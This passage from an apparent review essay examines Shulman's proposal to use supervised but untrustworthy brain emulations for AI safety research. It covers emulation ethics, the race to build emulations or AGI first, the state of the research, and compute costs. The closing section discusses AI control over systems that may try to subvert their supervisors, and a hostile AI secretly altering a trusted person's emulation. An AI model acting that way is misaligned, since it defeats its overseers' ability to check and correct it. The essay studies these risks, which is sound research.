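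OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good on balance, particularly if it gives her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, just as most people who buy meat do not pay for animals to live well. They also deny that a benefit cancels a wrong, since a person who punches a colleague wrongs her even if he once helped her get a raise. Giving pleasure to one copy also does not benefit another that the company has already deleted.

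Consent is a more promising defence, because a volunteer could agree to everything before the scan and the emulation would remember agreeing. But Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation is bound by a contract it had no part in signing. Bradley and Saad add that Emma can't give informed consent to tests that work only if she is deceived, that her consent would come partly from the process it is supposed to justify, and that it may lapse as her mind changes. Advance consent is therefore most convincing for a faithful copy of a well-informed volunteer. An altered emulation with damaged memories might not remember agreeing, and might no longer be someone who would agree.

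The defence closest to Shulman's reasoning is that a less scrupulous competitor would do something worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse helps create the race it appeals to, because if every company accepts it, every company has a reason to mistreat its emulations. They admit that the ethics of technological races is difficult and don't claim to have refuted the argument, but they think the leading company has a special duty not to make the race worse.

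These objections matter even if we are not sure that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that Emma has interests comparable to a person's below 1%. At 1%, ten billion subjective years of testing carry the same expected moral weight as 100 million years of human life. Finishing the project sooner does not by itself reduce this amount, because emulations still live through a thousand years if the research requires a thousand years of thought, even if only weeks pass outside.

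Shulman's 2012 abstract does not mention the emulations' welfare, but he has since written about the subject. At the start of *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman accept that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status.

Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest four policies. Governments could ban particular designs likely to be conscious or dangerous, fund research on AI safety and consciousness, and give legal protection to systems that may deserve it. They could also tax developers in proportion to how strongly a system shows signs of moral status, multiplied by how badly its treatment would wrong it if it had that status. Developers would owe almost nothing for using simple software but a great deal for confining and deleting humanlike emulations.

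Laws of this kind work only if someone enforces them. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski argues that several competing institutions would protect emulations' interests better than one central authority. This is a problem for a supervised project, where one organisation would control everything that happens to its emulations, and it suggests that someone outside the project should have the power to inspect it.

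Bradley and Saad also consider a worldwide moratorium on emulations and AI systems more advanced than the current leaders, lasting until people have an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment. They concede that this may be unrealistic. If it worked, developers could wait for trustworthy emulations without losing ground to competitors, and Shulman's main reason for using untrusted ones would disappear.

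## How was the proposal received, and does its order of events still look likely?

Shulman's talk seems to have drawn almost no published response. The journal issue that followed the conference did not include a full paper of the talk, so critics had none to answer.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), reviews proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI but doesn't cite Shulman's 2012 talk. It cites six other works that he wrote or co-wrote, and another paper from AGI-Impacts. It also discusses his 2010 idea of using machine intelligences to enforce treaties, and covers ways of confining an AGI, including resets and checks and balances. Sotala and Yampolskiy may never have seen the talk, so the omission is only weak evidence of what they would have thought of the argument.

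They treat emulation mainly as a way for people to keep up with AGI, but one footnote comes close to Shulman's reasoning. In it, they write that a population of emulations working to protect people from AGI would be helpful even if the emulations were not conscious or were different individuals from the originals.

### The case for emulation first

People have argued much more about whether emulations will arrive before other kinds of AGI, and whether they should, than about the proposal itself. The order matters to Shulman's proposal because supervisors would have little use for unreliable emulations if other software could already do the research better. Most of this debate is not a response to Shulman, and some of it predates his talk.

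In her 2011 abstract, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. She gives no numbers, and such a workshop attracts people with unusual views, so the poll is mainly evidence that the idea was popular in the circle where Shulman worked.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises three reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking emulation safer: people and emulations should be able to understand each other, emulations should inherit human values, and the rise from human-level ability to something far greater should be slower. The paper adds that human motives include aggression and a desire for power, so inheriting them could also be dangerous.

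*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a 2017 paper by Eth, who thought emulation was probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if developers emulated unusually moral people. The review notes that an emulation might behave less morally than the person it copies, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

Supporters also hope that emulations could check the work of AI systems more cheaply than people can, and that people would have less reason to build other AI if emulations existed. But an economy full of emulations would grow faster and produce more computers, which could speed up AI development.

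Another argument is that emulation is nearly all or nothing, so any emulation that works will have roughly the motives of its source. If that were true, Shulman's problem would hardly arise. He assumes instead that an emulation can work without having its source's motives. The usual reasons for preferring emulation are weaker for the emulations he describes, because an altered copy with damaged memories might not understand people well or share their values.

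### How emulation research could produce other AI

Salamon raised the main difficulty in the talk that presented her joint work with Shulman. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Salamon said all three would also speed up brain-like AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could help there. But designers of brain-like AI would also want a better account of how neurons compute more than anything else. She said she was most uncertain about whether people could make emulation come first.

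A recent Effective Altruism Forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, develops this worry into an argument against the whole field. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be a great help, perhaps even enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI, but worries about what researchers would produce along the way. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will get many useful parts working long before they can emulate a person. AI companies could then build on these "partial brain emulations", the author's term for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, such as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The author says that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be excellent, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a serious research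 programme is much more likely to end up in that range.

The post also describes how something like Shulman's untrustworthy emulations might arise. If researchers cannot find out how real neurons learn, they could fill the gap with machine learning and train the model until it performs well. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its inhuman way of learning took effect. Since it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be human, more training would tend to make it more capable without making it more faithful. An emulation made this way would have much the same faults as the ones Shulman imagined, which their makers would produce by altering damaged copies step by step.

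The author allows several exceptions. Emulation research might be good in some strategic circumstances, or if modeling only the brain's fast electrical activity turned out to be easy and useful. It might also be good if another group had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms, or if partial results were harder to exploit than the author expects. The author also makes an exception, but only "a little bit", for connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect.

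Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends connectomics more strongly in the LessWrong replies to the post. He agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably do harm. But he thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which small laboratories can already study without a map of the whole brain. The parts that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion consist of thousands of distinct groups of neurons, and he estimates that researchers carefully characterise only about ten a year. A wiring map would show them which groups to study first, and the results might help people give an AI a kind disposition.

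In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes argues that copying a brain without understanding it would be safer than reverse engineering it. He imagines a computer file that perfectly simulates a smart and kind adult but breaks whenever anyone changes it. He considers this a very good situation, because people could run many fast copies and let them take their time over AI safety. An emulation built through reverse engineering would be riskier, since its owners could also modify it to make it more powerful. But he thinks copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. He points out in the replies that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating the individual transistors.

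Another commenter thinks emulation is safer because people can check its progress. Ordinary scientists could compare an emulated mouse with a real one, but they have no comparable test for whether an AI has good goals. The same commenter doubts that leaks would matter much, since AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway. The post's author replies that somebody could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it into something quite different. The author adds that if governments did halt AI development, emulation research would undermine the halt by revealing new algorithms.

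Shulman's plan begins when productive but untrustworthy emulations already exist or are about to, so the advice not to build them comes too late. The worry about leaks still applies, because a project that uses fast emulations to make emulation more accurate would also learn a great deal about building brain-like AI, and its supervisors would have to keep those results secret. They could not solve this by using emulations too limited to be dangerous. Byrnes would not worry about a low-fidelity emulation that could not work out anything new, but such an emulation would also be useless as a researcher.

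### What researchers have emulated so far

The best recent account of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. For instance, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up.

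| Animal | Map of connections | Recording of activity | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly cover particular circuits |
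| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million neurons in the cortex | Early models of parts of the cortex |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex | Very small regions, in clinical settings | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The human map covers about 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

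Money and staff could solve much of the mapping problem, because researchers can take as long as they need to slice and image a dead brain. Recording a living brain's activity is harder. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough precision to see each signal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and from experiments on smaller animals. This gives some support to Shulman's premise that flawed emulations may come first, since a team could have an excellent map of someone's brain and still be guessing how its neurons behave.

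The rules for learning may be the hardest to get right. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, points out that most models so far keep the strength of connections fixed, so they cannot form new memories. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could hardly do research. The memo's author expects that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would still be coherent, but would diverge from the original person much as someone does after long use of a drug. With worse luck, it might be "effectively drunk or insane". The coherent but altered emulation is quite close to those in Shulman's abstract, which can do useful work but may not have the character of the person scanned.

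There has been some progress since the 2025 report, although the evidence is thin. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a self-published preprint, describes a March 2026 demonstration by the company Eon Systems in which a model of a complete fruit-fly wiring map controlled a simulated body. This is a real achievement if the account is accurate, but it does not establish that the model learns or behaves as a particular fly would.

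Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would require enormous investment. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, thinks that if emulation works in a small animal first, a convincing mouse emulation might cost roughly a billion dollars in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He adds that a human emulation could easily be 20 to 50 years out.

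AI has moved much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

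We can't tell from this trend when AGI will arrive, but the trend would have to reverse dramatically for human emulation to come first. The idea that AGI might come first is an old one. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected emulations to come after AGI, and thought they would be less competitive than minds designed for computers unless they became radically non-human.

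### Would early emulations be fast enough?

Even if emulations did arrive first, Shulman's argument also depends on people being able to run them quickly, which the 2026 memo gives reasons to doubt. By the memo's estimate, one detailed human emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its connections in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

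The emulation would run at no more than about five times human speed. The simulation has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to take one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so there would be no time left for the calculation. In 2024, researchers who simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips reached about 1/120 of real time.

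A fivefold increase in speed leaves little room for supervision. If checking takes a tenth as long as the original project, the overall speedup is about 3.3. If it takes a hundredth as long, the speedup is still only 4.8. More copies could work in parallel, but the memo's central estimate is that they would cost 40 to 200 times what a senior knowledge worker would charge for the same hours of thought, so a project could get more done by hiring people.

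These are rough estimates, and the memo's author used Claude extensively to produce them. They also describe a detailed emulation on hardware designed for other purposes. The low-fidelity emulations in Shulman's proposal might be much cheaper, since the memo cites an estimate that a computer could match the brain's mental work with about a thousandth of the calculation that a detailed biological model needs. Specialised chips might also help. In his abstract, Shulman also makes the population explosion depend on abundant computing power. If that comes only long after the first emulations, competitors would gain less from using untrustworthy ones and lose less by waiting for better ones.

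### If other AI comes first

Shulman (2023) considered the opposite order in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, a forum comment about human enhancement. He argued that improvements to human brains could not keep pace with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months, but that advanced AGI could quickly develop emulation. He still described emulation as an alternative path to AGI, with the problem Salamon had raised that understanding pieces of the brain might let people build brain-inspired AGI before they could emulate anyone in particular. He thought emulation was relatively promising as something to attempt with the help of early AGI.

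He and Salamon had known of this option before the 2012 talk. Their joint presentation mentions a sequence in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations, which then help build more sophisticated AGI. Yudkowsky assumed the same order when he posed the problem of faithful simulation in 2016.

"Quickly" may still mean a year or more. The memo's author expects a superintelligent AI to remove most of the intellectual obstacles but not the physical ones. Working out the rules that neurons follow would take three to twelve months, including one to three months for neurons grown for experiments to mature. Testing the method on mice and then scanning a human brain would each take another two to four months. If AI is improving as fast as Shulman expects, it could be far ahead of any human mind by the time the first emulation is ready. The author therefore thinks emulations would matter mainly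 if countries agreed to stop developing more advanced AI in the meantime, and puts the chance that countries will agree to this and also find emulations useful at about 1%.

If that happened, other AI systems would take over the role of the untrusted workers in Shulman's plan, and trustworthy emulations could still be the goal. Researchers in the field of AI control now study the similar problem of how to get useful work from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their supervisors. In his 2023 comment, Shulman warns against giving an untrusted AI the power to read and alter living brains. Asking it to build an emulation instead would protect those brains, but a hostile AI could alter the copy of a trusted person, and the supervisors would have to notice the change.
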